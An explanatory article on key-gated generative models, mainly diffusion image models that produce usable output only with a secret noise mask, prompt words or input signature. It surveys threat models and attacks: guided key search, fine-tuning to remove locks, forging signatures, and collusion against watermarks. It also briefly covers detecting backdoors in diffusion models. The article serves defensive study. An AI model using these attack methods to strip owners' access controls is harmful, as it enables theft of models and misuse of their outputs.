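# Restricting access to high-quality generative model outputs with secret keys

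## What is a key-gated generative model?

A key-gated generative model produces good images, audio or text only when the generation process uses a secret key. Someone with a complete copy of the model but no key can still run it, but gets noise, a blur, a warning image or some other poor substitute. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026, and most of it concerns images.

A small face generator shows the effect. Tanaka and Nakamura (2025), in *Access Control for Diffusion Models by Random Masking*, trained an image model on 16,000 celebrity photographs using an unusual kind of random noise, and the recipe for that noise is the key. With the key, the model produced recognisable faces: a standard face detector found one in 98.4% of 320 sampled images. With a randomly chosen wrong key, the same model produced grainy noise, and the detector found a face in 0.9%. With the ordinary noise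 that any downloader would try first, most outputs were close to a single flat colour and the detector found nothing. The file of weights is identical in all three cases. (These numbers cover a user who runs the model as supplied and either guesses a key at random or goes without one. Tanaka and Nakamura did not test anyone who retrains or alters the model.)

### How the models generate

The face generator is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from noise and removing it in steps. Training runs the other way. It takes a real picture $x_0$ and buries it in noise over $T$ steps, each of which fades the picture slightly and mixes in a fresh noise pattern $\epsilon$:

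$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\beta_t$ is a small number that the designer fixes in advance. The steps collapse into one formula, so training can jump straight to any stage:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,\qquad \bar\alpha_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\beta_s)$$

When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5, the picture and the noise have equal weight. By the last step, $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to zero and the picture is almost gone. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the noisy image $x_t$ and the step number $t$ and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. It is trained only on this task, by reducing the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$.

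To generate, the sampler draws a pattern of pure noise $x_T$, the initial noise, and then works down from $t=T$ to $t=1$:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+c_t\,\epsilon$$

The bracket subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise. The last term adds a small amount of fresh noise, of size $c_t$, at every step except the final one. Two features of this loop matter for keys. The network works only on the kind of noise it was trained on, normally independent draws from a standard bell curve for every pixel. Each step also starts from the previous step's result, so an early mistake affects every later step.

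Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion run the denoising loop on a compressed representation of the image (a latent), which saves a lot of computation. *Beyond Semantic Prompts* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes the parts of these models. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoiser, in these models a network called a U-Net, removes noise step by step, guided by those vectors. A decoder then expands the finished latent into the image. In Stable Diffusion v1.5, the latent is a 64-by-64 grid and the image is 512 by 512 pixels.

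Language models work differently. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary given all the tokens so far:

$$P(\text{text})=P(w_1)\cdot P(w_2\mid w_1)\cdot P(w_3\mid w_1,w_2)\cdots$$

where $w_1$ is the first token, $w_2$ the second, and so on.

The sampler draws one token from that distribution, appends it and runs the network again. There is no initial noise pattern or image decoder, so there are fewer places to put a key.

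### The definition, and where a key can enter

Gai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *PCDiff*, supply a definition general enough for the whole family. Let $I=\text{Generate}(M,K)$ be the output of model $M$ with key $K$, let $Q$ measure quality, and let $\tau$ be a threshold. The model is key-gated if

$$Q(I)\ge\tau \ \text{ when } K=K_{\text{valid}},\qquad Q(I)<\tau \ \text{ with any other key or none.}$$

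An attacker wins by getting $Q\ge\tau$ without the valid key.

The definition fixes neither $Q$ nor $\tau$. An owner who sets $\tau$ just below the original model's quality can therefore satisfy it with fairly mild damage to the outputs, and a thief may find slightly degraded images good enough. The inequality also applies only to running $M$ with a wrong key, so it doesn't cover a thief who has the weights and runs an altered model $M'$ instead.

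Researchers have tried inserting the key at nearly every stage of generation. Some systems put it in the prompt. *Identity Lock* (2025) trains a language model to work only after a wake phrase containing the model's name. In the image system of Fangming Shi and colleagues, the provider adds special words before the customer's description. The system produces a clear picture with all of the special words, a blurred preview with only the first, and a black rectangle with none.

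For models that turn one image into another, the key can go into the input image. *GoodDiffusion* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a faint signature pattern to the picture the user wants sharpened or repaired, and without it the model returns a fixed warning image. Tanaka and Nakamura put the key in the initial noise instead. *Public Diffusion Models, Private Images* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds key-dependent noise to the network's noise prediction at every denoising step. This is a borderline case, because the key protects one picture that its owner has encrypted with the model, while the model itself stays public.

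The key can also go into the decoder, where Gai and colleagues build layers that expect a 128-bit string. Fangming Shi's system takes its key as words in the prompt but also does its gating in the decoder, so a key can enter in one place and act in another. A third option is to use the model's weights. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the owner makes the model unusable by changing a small set of especially sensitive parameters, and the key is a list of their positions and the true values that restore the model. This is close to simply withholding part of the model. *LLA* (2025) puts the lock in the accelerator chip that runs the model, so the owner can publish every parameter.

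### Measuring good and bad output

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS each compare an output with a reference picture, usually the one the unprotected model would have made from the same starting point. For ordinary 8-bit images, PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) is $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$ decibels, where MSE is the mean squared pixel error, and higher is better. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and identical pictures score 1. LPIPS measures how far apart two pictures are in the internal features of a trained vision network, so identical pictures score 0. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) found that such features matched human judgements of similarity much better than PSNR or SSIM did.

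The three access levels of Fangming Shi's system illustrate the scales. The reference is the original decoder's output from the same latent.

| Output | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture, full access | 45.1 | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.8 |
| Blurred preview | 21.3 | 0.597 | 0.685 | 174.9 |
| Black image | 6.5 | 0.010 | 1.008 | 448.4 |

On a pixel scale from 0 to 255, 45 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 1.4, 21 dB to about 22, and 6.5 dB to about 121.

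All three measures record how far an output is from the reference, not how good it looks. If a wrong key produced a sharp, convincing portrait of someone else, PSNR would be very low, but the image would still be useful to a thief. A low PSNR without the key is therefore weak evidence that the output is poor unless someone has also looked at the images.

FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, needs no matching reference, because it compares two groups of images. A vision network called Inception turns each image into a list of features. FID then treats each group's features as a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and measures the gap between real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images:

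$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower scores are better. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the ImageNet benchmark, real photographs held back from training score 1.68, many recent generators score around 1.5 or below, and a many-step generator forced to finish in one step scores about 290. The face generator's scores of 27.4 with the key and 299.7 with a wrong one are roughly consistent with these results.

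FID measures image quality only roughly. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of quality measures for medical AI, recommends it for comparing models on the same data, not as an absolute grade, because the score depends on the images used for comparison. For example, the prompt-word system's full-access pictures score 0.8 against the original decoder's output but 71.3 against the wholly original model's, because the owner's retraining also changed the denoiser. Its blurred previews score 175 in one test and 105 in another, while their PSNR barely changes. Yang and colleagues note that a reliable estimate takes far more than 2,048 images, but Gai and colleagues computed their FID scores from 500. Yang and colleagues also found that FID can misrank models, since some of their better-looking ones scored worse.

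The usual metric for language models is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, and a model that assigned equal probability to every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary would score 50,000.

### From locked classifiers to locked generators

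Researchers trained classifiers to need a secret key before they applied the idea to generators. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*, MaungMaung and Kiya (2021) divided each training image into small blocks, scrambled the pixel values in each block according to a key, and trained a classifier on the results. An authorised user scrambles a new photograph the same way before submitting it. In one version, the key selects about half the values in each 4-by-4 block to invert, turning light to dark and dark to light. On a ten-class benchmark, that classifier scored 93.4% with the right key and an average of 12.7% over 1,000 wrong keys, compared with 10% for random guessing and 95.5% for an unprotected classifier. The protection was sensitive to block size, and with 16-by-16 blocks, wrong keys still gave 88.3%.

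MaungMaung and Kiya also attacked their own locks. Their attacker has the stolen model, knows the scrambling method and rearranges a guessed key step by step, keeping each change that raises accuracy. The attack reached only 37.4% accuracy against the inversion lock, but 81.0% against a variant that encrypts selected pixel values.

Ito, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *Access Control of Semantic Segmentation Models Using Encrypted Feature Maps*, studied models that label every pixel of an image. Scrambling blocks of the input reduces these models' accuracy too much, so the researchers instead shuffled the channels of one feature map, a stack of intermediate results inside the network. With the key, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 65.2%, compared with 65.8% for an unprotected model. Without the key, it fell to 3.5%.

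Scrambling the input does not carry over directly to image generators because, as Tanaka and Nakamura explain, a classifier takes a picture as input, whereas a generator produces one as output. A model that starts from noise has no input picture to scramble. If it is trained on scrambled pictures, it will presumably learn to make scrambled pictures, which anyone can then try to piece together. Some methods for generators still adapt the older ideas. Qin and colleagues put their signature in the input picture of an image-to-image model. Gai and colleagues apply the key to features inside the decoder, much as Ito and colleagues did inside a segmentation network.

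### Watermarks and logins

MaungMaung and Kiya described their method as closer to authorisation, and said it was not a watermark. A watermark is a hidden signal, in the outputs or in the weights, that lets an owner later prove where an output or model came from, but the watermarked model works equally well for everybody. *ModelLock* (2024) points out that someone who steals such a model can produce fake content with it, or fine-tune it for another job at negligible cost, and that proof of ownership prevents neither. Qin and colleagues add that the pictures may already have spread widely by the time anyone detects the mark.

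Key gating and watermarking can work together. In Fangming Shi's system, the special words that unlock the picture also encode a 48-bit customer number, which the model hides in the image. But watermarking has had far more attention. The survey *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes key-based "model locking" as a small family next to watermarking and attribution, and lists three representative locking methods and twelve for watermarking models.

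A login, like a key, refuses service in advance. But it runs on the owner's server, in front of the model, so it doesn't protect a copy of the weights taken from that server. A key is supposed to protect the copy too, because the model cannot generate well without it. Not every scheme with special inputs has this property. In the scheme by Fangming Shi and colleagues, the server checks the subscription and writes the special words itself, so customers never handle them. Yet the system's vocabulary file lists those words, and the opening word followed by any twelve of the customer-number words gives full access. A thief with the files and a description of the format could type them in. *Identity Lock* addresses the opposite case, in which an attacker has stolen the login but not the model. The stolen credential still gives access to the server, but the model does nothing useful until it receives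 the wake phrase.

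## Who is the key meant to stop, and what do they already have?

Researchers lock generative models for two reasons, which affect how good an attacker's output has to be. Gai and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and Fangming Shi and colleagues want to protect an owner's income, so a thief needs output good enough to replace the paid product. Tanaka and Nakamura want to keep fake images out of circulation, and *LOCKEY* (Singh, Takahashi and colleagues, 2024) aims to do the same for fake audio. A fraudster may need only a face that looks real at a glance, so a lock that makes pictures unsaleable can still fail to prevent fraud.

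Attackers also differ in what they can access. A black-box attacker can only send requests and see outputs. A white-box attacker can run and change the model's weights and code but doesn't have the key.

### Five attackers, roughly in order of strength

The weakest attacker is a member of the public using a hosted service, who can type prompts and keep the results. Fangming Shi and colleagues have unregistered, trial and lapsed users in mind. These users want a clear picture without a subscription, and the obvious method is to run a blurred preview through sharpening software. It may be easier to complete the full-access format by hand. The server already supplies the opening special word for trial users, so a trial user would only have to begin a description with twelve of the customer-number words. The server therefore has to strip those words from whatever customers type.

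A customer can also collect enough good outputs to train a substitute model. *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes this attacker, who needs no access to the weights or the training data. A key that only separates subscribers from everyone else does not stop this attacker, who can subscribe and train on the images they receive.

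Someone who downloads a published model without the key has the weights and the code, and can privately try as many keys as they like. Tanaka and Nakamura assume that someone guessing the key at random already knows how strongly the noise varies. Such a guess matches about half of the secret pattern. They did not test closer guesses, and they leave accidental use of a similar pattern to future work.

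Unlimited tries matter most when keys are short. Singh and colleagues use 16-bit keys and train their models to accept 655 of the 65,536 possible keys, so a random guess works about once in 100 tries. On their speech model, about 1% of the invalid keys also gave fairly good audio, with a signal-to-distortion ratio above 20 decibels, compared with averages of 26 for valid keys and 1.3 for invalid ones. That adds roughly 650 usable keys, about as many as the model was trained to accept. They plan to make the keys longer.

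A thief who copies a customer's running model has everything the downloader has, and perhaps more. Qin and colleagues consider an owner who gives the model to a customer but keeps the service that signs each input picture. The thief breaks into the customer's server and takes a working copy of the model, but cannot reach the signature service. In a harder test, the thief also has 10,000 pairs of degraded and clean pictures and knows that the signature is something added to the input. The thief succeeds by finding a substitute signature that works on new pictures. Gai and colleagues assume a thief who has the full model and its configuration files, understands the key mechanism, and may remove layers, try other keys or repair the output afterwards.

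A thief who breaks into a customer's server might also find the customer's records. In the scheme by Qin and colleagues, a signed picture is a fixed blend of 90% original and 10% signature, so anyone with both versions of a picture can calculate its signature. If the records include such pairs, they would be ideal for training a network to forge signatures. The researchers tried to train one without these pairs and failed, and they suggest that this is hard without supervision from the signature service. They did not test an attack that uses the pairs.

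Qin and colleagues assume the thief has little computing power, since a thief with plenty could train a new model instead of stealing one. But they allow a thief searching for the signature 100 rounds of optimisation on batches of 256 pairs, and in a separate test, 50 rounds of fine-tuning with the same batch size removed the protection completely. The two attacks take roughly the same amount of computation, so a thief with the computing power they allow can already remove the protection. They reply that the fine-tuned copy is no better than a model trained from scratch.

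An authorised user who passes on the key already has the model, the key and good outputs. The leak succeeds if a stranger can generate freely and the model's owner cannot tell who shared the key. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which protects image classifiers on customers' devices, assumes that customers may pry into the model but do not intentionally share keys. Tanaka and Nakamura give every authorised user the same key, so a leaked copy identifies nobody. Singh and colleagues give each user a different key, which the model also hides in the audio as a watermark, so the model's owner can trace a leaked key to the user who first received it.

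Several customers can defeat that kind of tracing by working together. This gains them nothing if they all hold the same key, but they can blend personalised copies. In *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (2026), the attackers average their versions of one recording, and succeed if the hidden identity in the result matches none of them. They need no unwatermarked recording and no access to the watermark reader. If they know the hidden identities, they can also try to frame a chosen outsider. Two users of the model by Singh and colleagues could presumably try the same attack by running one input with both keys, but Singh and colleagues tested robustness only on one user's audio at a time.

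Customers can also average whole models. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a group of customers can easily build a model whose hidden fingerprint does not reliably match any member's, and proposes a defence. In the scheme of *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025), averaging two customers' weights greatly reduced image quality, which makes the attack less attractive. In the statistical approach of *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), the owner puts a random selection of fingerprints in each copy so that a group cannot evade all the checks. All three papers study tracing rather than locking the model.

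### Everything but the key

Cryptographers design for an attacker who knows everything about a system except the key, an assumption called Kerckhoffs's principle. Designs are hard to keep secret because code leaks, employees leave, and researchers publish these schemes anyway. A key is a random string, which is easier to protect than a design and usually easier to replace.

*WoE Wrote It?* (2026), a paper on watermarking language models, follows the principle closely. Its attacker has the weights, knows the method and can retrain the model, but lacks a secret seed and the original unmarked model. The attacker in *VertMark* (2026) also knows the general mechanism, but that scheme keeps its training corpus and word statistics secret as well, which an owner cannot replace as easily as a seed.

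*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) also keeps part of its method secret. It feeds a network random combinations of the rows of a secret matrix, and hides where and how strongly these signals enter. When an attacker knew all of this, any random combination worked, and a digit classifier scored 99.2%. But hiding the method gave no protection against another attacker, who used none of the secrets and brought the classifier to 97.9% by fine-tuning the stolen weights on 50 labelled images.

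Gai and colleagues accept the principle in their threat model but rely partly on a hidden layout. Their 128-bit key is too long to guess by trying every possibility. They also argue that a thief cannot tell the layers they added to the decoder from the original ones, and so would have to test combinations. By their own formula, one of their main configurations leaves 244 combinations. At their reported speed of about seven seconds per batch of images, testing them all would take about half an hour. They say the search time grows exponentially with the number of added layers, but their formula grows only polynomially. The thief may not have to search at all, because they built on Stable Diffusion 2.1, a published model, and left its original layers unchanged. Putting the public decoder back would presumably restore clear pictures, but their reported attacks do not include this.

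### What each paper assumes

| Work | Attacker | Holds | Lacks | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fangming Shi and colleagues | Users without full access | Prompt box, restricted outputs | Subscription; the server adds the secret words | Sharpening previews; bypassing the control modules |
| Tanaka and Nakamura | Downloader | Model, noise strength | Noise pattern | Random wrong pattern; ordinary noise |
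| Singh and colleagues | User avoiding the watermark | Weights, code, own key | Good audio without a watermark | Invalid keys; noise added inside the model |
| Gai and colleagues | Thief | Model, configuration, key mechanism | 128-bit key | Wrong key; removing layers; repairing images |
| Qin and colleagues | Thief on a customer's server | Weights, architecture; sample pairs in some tests | Signature service, large computing budget | No signature; substitute signatures; fine-tuning |
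| Song and colleagues | Outsider with the files | Disguised model and its software | User key and credential | Missing credential; search for hidden factors |
| Yan | Outsider with leaked weights | Weights, some labelled data | Secret matrix, injection settings | No key; fine-tuning; reusing early layers |

The scores in these papers cannot be ranked against each other, because each score depends on the attacker as well as the model. For example, Qin and colleagues built a simpler version of their scheme with one fixed signature and tested it on enlarging small pictures. The model gave usable results for 0% of unsigned inputs, which would have looked like perfect protection if they had run no other test. After the thief had worked out a substitute signature, the same model gave usable results for 98.5%.

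Fangming Shi and colleagues compare their results with those of Gai and colleagues and point to their own wider gap between full and restricted outputs. Their caption notes that the test conditions differ, and the difference is large. One configuration by Gai and colleagues scores 24.6 decibels when a thief runs the stolen model with a wrong key. Fangming Shi and colleagues report 21.3 decibels for a blurred preview, but from a system whose server has already chosen the restricted prompt. When they let an attacker bypass their control modules, they showed blurred pictures but gave no scores, so the most relevant comparison is missing. A fair ranking would need the same attacks, budget and quality measure for both schemes.

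None of these schemes stops an authorised user from misusing good outputs. The key determines whether the model makes a clear picture, but after that the picture is an ordinary file that the user can crop, post or use in a fraud. Tanaka and Nakamura acknowledge this, and argue that having to apply for authorisation is a deterrent. Qin and colleagues' signature service could do slightly more, since it receives every input and could refuse some. It would still have no control over the result, and customers would have to send all their pictures to the model's owner.

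### When a key leaks

If a static key leaks after the weights are public, the model is unprotected, because the owner cannot make downloaded copies reject the old key. The model learned that key during training, so a new key requires further training and a new release. This protects only the new version, and people who are happy with the old one have no reason to switch. Yan recommends changing keys regularly, limiting the rate of requests and watching for unusual use. These measures suit a hosted model, but a downloaded copy has no server to enforce them.

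Personal keys help the owner find the source of a leak, but they don't necessarily let the owner cancel a key. In the scheme of Singh and colleagues, the weights determine which keys are valid, so a copy already in circulation will accept a leaked key indefinitely. If a stranger uses a leaked key or guesses a valid one, the owner will trace the resulting audio to the registered user instead.

Song and colleagues' credentials look easier to manage, because the owner can add a customer by issuing a small file, without changing the model. But every file unlocks the same list of correcting factors, and the check runs on the customer's device. A customer who copied the factors out of memory could publish them, and they would work for anyone able to bypass the check, which Song and colleagues accept that attackers may do. To make the published factors useless, the owner would have to issue a new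 version of the model with different ones, and the old version would still run.

Revocation is simplest when the secret stays with the owner. In Fangming Shi and colleagues' scheme, the owner can end a subscription on the server. If only the special words leaked, the owner could rename them in the vocabulary file without retraining, because the model responds to their token numbers. In Qin and colleagues' scheme, the owner can immediately stop signing for a customer, even though the customer still has the weights. Signatures already issued keep working, but only for the pictures they belong to.

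Such a service also concentrates the risk. *SPRINT* (2025), a paper on identifying which model made an image, notes that leaking one model's secret compromises only that model's verification, while leaking a global secret compromises the whole system. Qin and colleagues' signature network is a global secret. Anyone who obtained it could sign any picture for any stolen copy, and the owner would have to retrain both the network and the model because they are trained together.

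## How can the noise in the sampler serve as the key?

Most diffusion models train on ordinary noise, independent draws from a bell curve, which takes one line of code to produce. Tanaka and Nakamura replace it with noise generated by a secret method, so someone who doesn't know the method starts the sampler from noise that the network never learned to remove.

### Training on secret noise

The noise used as the key must be compatible with a training shortcut that adds any amount of noise to a picture in one calculation. The shortcut works because independent draws from bell curves centred on zero add up to another draw of the same type. Tanaka and Nakamura therefore keep the bell curve and its centre, and vary only the strength of the noise from place to place.

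They cut each picture into square blocks of $n$ by $n$ pixels, separately in the red, green and blue channels. Before training starts, a random choice gives every block one of two variances, $\sigma^2$ or $1/\sigma^2$. The list of variances is the mask $m$, which never changes afterwards. To make noise for training, they draw ordinary noise $z$ and scale it entry by entry:

$$\epsilon=\sqrt{m}\odot z,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\text{diag}(m))$$

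The expression $\text{diag}(m)$ means that the values are independent and each has its own variance. The network then learns to predict $\epsilon$ in the usual way, and authorised users receive $m$ as their key. The two variances are reciprocals because neural networks are most stable when their inputs are around plus or minus one. If both variances were large or both were small, the inputs would move away from that range.

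If the pictures are 64 by 64 pixels and the blocks are 2 by 2, each channel has 32 × 32 blocks, so the mask has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 entries. Each entry takes one of two values, so the key is 3,072 bits (384 bytes) long and there are $2^{3072}$ possible keys. With $\sigma=3$, the variances are 9 and 1/9, so the noise is typically about 3 in size in high-variance blocks and about 1/3 in low-variance blocks. The same pixel can have high variance in red and low variance in green.

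At the stage where ordinary noise would have the same weight as the picture, masked noise has three times the picture's weight in a loud block and only a third of it in a quiet one. During generation, the picture therefore emerges early in the quiet blocks and late in the loud ones, in a pattern that depends on the mask. Dividing the noising formula by $\sqrt m$ gives another way to see this:

$$\frac{x_t}{\sqrt m}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\frac{x_0}{\sqrt m}+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;z$$

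This is the ordinary process with ordinary noise, applied to a picture whose contrast is a third of normal in the loud blocks and three times normal in the quiet ones. The model in effect learns distorted pictures, and the mask both sets and reverses the distortion. The lock therefore resembles the older classifiers with scrambled inputs more than it first appears to.

The sampler applies the key's mask $m$ to the initial noise, $x_T=\sqrt m\odot z$, and to the fresh noise it adds at every step except the last. A user with a random wrong mask gets about half the blocks right, and in the other half the noise is nine times too strong or too weak. Ordinary unmasked noise is wrong in every block, but only by a factor of three.

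The second entry point may add little security, because the attacker chooses the sampler. Well-known deterministic samplers add no fresh noise, so an attacker using one would need only the correct initial noise. Tanaka and Nakamura did not report a test with such a sampler.

### What the experiment measured

In the main experiment, the face generator scored an FID of 27.4 with its key and 299.7 with a random wrong key. It used $n=2$, $\sigma=3$ and 16,000 training photographs from CelebA, a public collection. Tanaka and Nakamura could not compute FID for ordinary noise because the outputs it produced varied too little.

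Tanaka and Nakamura's model got a good FID score, but they computed it against its training photographs, so a model that had partly memorised them would also score well. They also give no score for an ordinary model with the same network and training photographs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the lock reduces quality for authorised users.

They also trained models on 3,200 photographs, with $\sigma$ from 2 to 5 and blocks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels. With $\sigma=2$, wrong keys did too little damage, and the face detector still often found faces in the outputs of some models. This is expected, because the two variances become equal and the mask disappears as $\sigma$ approaches 1. With $\sigma=5$, even the correct key gave relatively poor images, probably because the picture in a loud block has only a fifth of its normal strength relative to the noise. They recommend values between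 3 and 4. With suitable settings, these smaller models scored below 50 with the correct key and above 150 with a wrong one, a much narrower gap than in the main experiment.

Block size determines the length of the key. For 64-by-64 pictures, the lengths are:

| Block size | Key length (bits) |
|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 3,072 |
| 4 × 4 | 768 |
| 8 × 8 | 192 |
| 16 × 16 | 48 |

Block size had little clear effect on FID, so a longer key seems to do no harm by that measure. But the face detector found more faces in the wrong-key images when the blocks were small. These images are covered in block-sized grains, and fine grain hides a face less well than coarse grain. Tanaka and Nakamura think this is peculiar to faces and suggest choosing the block size by FID instead. However, a lock meant to prevent fake portraits fails if the face is still recognisable under the grain.

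### Could an attacker work out the mask?

Guessing 3,072 bits is hopeless. Even if any mask with 90% of its blocks correct gave good pictures, a random guess would succeed less than once in $2^{1631}$ tries. For comparison, the common encryption standard AES-128 has $2^{128}$ keys.

But the experiment tested only masks that were about half right. A random mask matches 1,536 of the 3,072 blocks on average, and almost always between 47% and 53% of them. The chance of matching even 60% is below one in $10^{26}$. The FID of 299.7 applies only to these masks, and there is no measurement for masks that are 70% or 95% right.

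Tanaka and Nakamura worry that someone could use a similar mask by accident, but a deliberate search for the right mask seems more dangerous. If pictures improve gradually as more blocks become correct, an attacker can start with a random mask, flip one block at a time and keep every flip that helps. One pass through the blocks takes 3,072 trials. Whether this works depends on how quality changes with the number of correct blocks, which the model's owner can easily measure. *Attack-Resistant Watermarking for AIGC Image Forensics via Diffusion-based Semantic Deflection* (2026) reports a similar test of a watermark whose key is a noise pattern of 16,384 values. The test adds increasing amounts of random error to the key and records how often the damaged key still passes an ownership check. At a mean squared error of 0.29, the key passed 0.45% of the time. The mean squared error between two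 unrelated keys averages 2, so the check can distinguish keys that are much more alike than unrelated keys would be.

Research on classifiers shows that finding a working key can be easy even when the number of possible keys is huge. *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2021) shuffles the intermediate results of an image classifier according to a key. (AprilPyone is the same person as MaungMaung, of the earlier pixel-scrambling locks.) One version shuffled 2,048 positions, so it had 2,048! possible keys, a number with nearly 6,000 digits. The attacker knew where the shuffling took place, tried about 2.1 million swaps and kept those that raised accuracy. The resulting key gave 89.3% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for the correct one. The same attack reached only 20.2% against a version with far fewer possible keys (256!).

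Guided searches can also stall, as one did at 37.4% against MaungMaung and Kiya's 48-bit inversion lock. The classifier results therefore don't show that a guided search would break the mask, but they do show that $2^{3072}$ is the wrong measure of its security, because that number applies only to an attacker who learns nothing from a failed guess.

An attacker with the weights could learn something from each guess at the mask without generating any images. They could add noise to a few face photographs using the guessed mask, then run the network once and measure its error in predicting that noise. Training made this error small for the true mask, and the attacker can measure it separately for each block, so a block with the wrong variance would presumably stand out. The grain in the wrong-key images might give a similar hint, if it is worst in the blocks where the guess is wrong. Nobody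 has reported trying either attack on the mask, so their success rate is unknown, but both would exploit the network's dependence on the mask, which the lock needs in order to work.

Work on backdoors gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. A backdoored diffusion model produces an image chosen by the attacker when the initial noise contains a hidden pattern. The pattern's effect has to survive every denoising step, so *Elijah* (2023) searches the model for a shift in the noise that the network carries from one step to the next. *TERD* (2024) covers several types of backdoor with one formula and first makes a rough estimate of the pattern using a substitute distribution. Both methods look for a shift in the mean of the noise. The mask changes only the variance and leaves the mean at zero, so neither method would work on it without changes.

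An attacker might also retrain the model to accept ordinary noise without the mask. AprilPyone and Kiya tried the equivalent on their classifiers with 1,000 labelled images, and accuracy rose from around 10% or less to between 69% and 95%, depending on where the key acted. Tanaka and Nakamura report no such test. Retraining would matter little for their face model, since anyone can download the same photographs and train an unlocked model, but it would matter a great deal for a large commercial model, because a thief has a strong reason to avoid paying for the original training.

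The survey by Shi and colleagues lists robustness to adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, as an open problem in protecting visual models generally. The evidence on the mask so far covers only people who do not try to adapt to it.

### Moving the secret into the latent

The 2025 model works directly on pixels and takes no prompt, so it is far from the systems people use. *Access Control for Latent Diffusion Models Using the Covariance Matrix* (Tanaka and Nakamura, 2026) extends the idea to latent diffusion models. The work was scheduled for a technical meeting in Sapporo in July 2026, and its keywords include "non-diagonal covariance matrix".

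With the diagonal matrix of the first scheme, every noise value is independent of every other. A non-diagonal one makes some of them rise and fall together. The standard way to produce such noise is to multiply ordinary noise by a matrix:

$$\epsilon=Lz,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=LL^{\top}$$

A Stable Diffusion latent with 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 values has about 134 million pairs that could be correlated, so a secret pattern of correlations can be much more complex than a list of high-noise and low-noise blocks. It might also hinder an attacker who tests one block at a time, since the noise in one place would depend on the noise elsewhere. The conference record contains no measurements, and the weights would still contain traces of the more complex secret.

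### Keyed noise for a single picture

Zhang and colleagues avoid that last problem by using a public model that doesn't depend on the key. Their key protects only an encrypted picture, such as a face or a medical scan. Someone without the key can load the same Stable Diffusion model, start from fresh noise and generate as many good images as they like.

The method relies on inversion, which runs the sampler in reverse to turn a finished picture into a noise-like latent. The model can then rebuild the picture from that latent. If the process uses no key, anyone who obtains the latent can recover the picture with the public model.

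Ordinary inversion is slightly inexact. Going from step $t$ to step $t+1$ uses the network's noise prediction at $t$, whereas undoing the move requires the prediction at $t+1$, and the two usually differ. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a sampler called O-BELM, which links three neighbouring steps and calls the network only on the middle one. They add keyed noise $\delta_i$ to each prediction. Encryption moves away from the picture:

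$$x_{i+1}=a'_i\,x_{i-1}+b'_i\,x_i+c'_i\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_i,i)+\delta_i\right)$$

Decryption moves back towards it:

$$x_{i-1}=a_i\,x_{i+1}+b_i\,x_i+c_i\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_i,i)+\delta_i\right)$$

The coefficients depend only on the noise schedule, and the second equation is the first one rearranged. With the correct key, $\delta_i$ is the same in both directions and cancels. If the user's key gives $\delta'_i$ instead, the first decrypted step is wrong by $c_i(\delta'_i-\delta_i)$. That error changes the input to the next network prediction, and each further step adds another mismatch.

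The system produces $\delta_i$ by hashing the key together with the step number and a seed for the particular picture, then feeding the result to a cryptographic random number generator. Changing a single bit of the key gives unrelated noise, so a nearly correct key is no better than a random one. An attacker therefore cannot improve a guess gradually, as they could in a guided search for the mask. Hashing would not protect the mask in the same way. Even if a short hashed password generated the mask, an attacker could ignore the password and search for the mask directly, because the model uses the same mask for every picture, whereas the noise changes with each one.

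Zhang and colleagues tested 200 images from each of three public collections, using four versions of Stable Diffusion. With 20 steps and keyed noise of variance 1, they report:

| Key | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25.4 | 0.73 | 9.1 |
| One bit wrong | 5.8 | 0.03 | 576.9 |
| None | 5.8 | 0.03 | 641.0 |

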